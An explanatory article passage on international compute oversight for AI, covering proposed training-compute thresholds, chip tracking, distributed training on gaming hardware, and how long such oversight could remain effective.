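Anyone who downloads a model's weights can skip the original training. To account for this, Scher and colleagues proposed an international agreement in 2025, summarised by Koopmanschap and Barten, that would ban further training of an existing model using more than 10^23 FLOP. A violator would need about 29 H100s, which fit in four servers, running for 100 days. The proposal would also require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. No method of outside detection could enforce this requirement, so it would depend almost entirely on tracking chips from the factory.

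Tracking is weakest for consumer hardware. Gaming graphics cards can also train neural networks, but Koopmanschap and Barten analyse only specialised AI chips. One card has too little memory for a large model, so Pluralis Research has developed a method that splits the model between computers. Pluralis used it to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model with a network of volunteers. The model is tiny by frontier standards, but if the method worked for much larger ones, governments could hardly monitor every gaming computer.

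### How long can compute oversight last?

These trends lead some researchers to argue that compute oversight will work only for a limited time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. They think governments could still track new chips and monitor known data centres as the threshold fell, although it would cost more. But if investigators couldn't find hidden sites, oversight would cover only the compute that owners chose to declare.

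The reply is that the most capable models will continue to need the largest clusters. Leading developers can also use any new method that makes training more efficient, and they have far more chips. Since August 2024, the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. A hidden developer would also have fewer chips for the experiments that produce better methods, so it would depend more on copying methods from others.

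This is a good argument for using compute to keep track of the frontier, but it is much less reassuring about specific dangers. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous if a better model existed elsewhere. Oversight might only delay the spread of that ability by a few years, but the delay could be valuable if governments used it to improve their defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

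Governments could also try to slow the fall in required compute. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying restrictions such as bans on certain kinds of research. These would be much harder to enforce than limits on chips, because inspectors can't count the copies of a new training method that can spread through a paper or a conversation.
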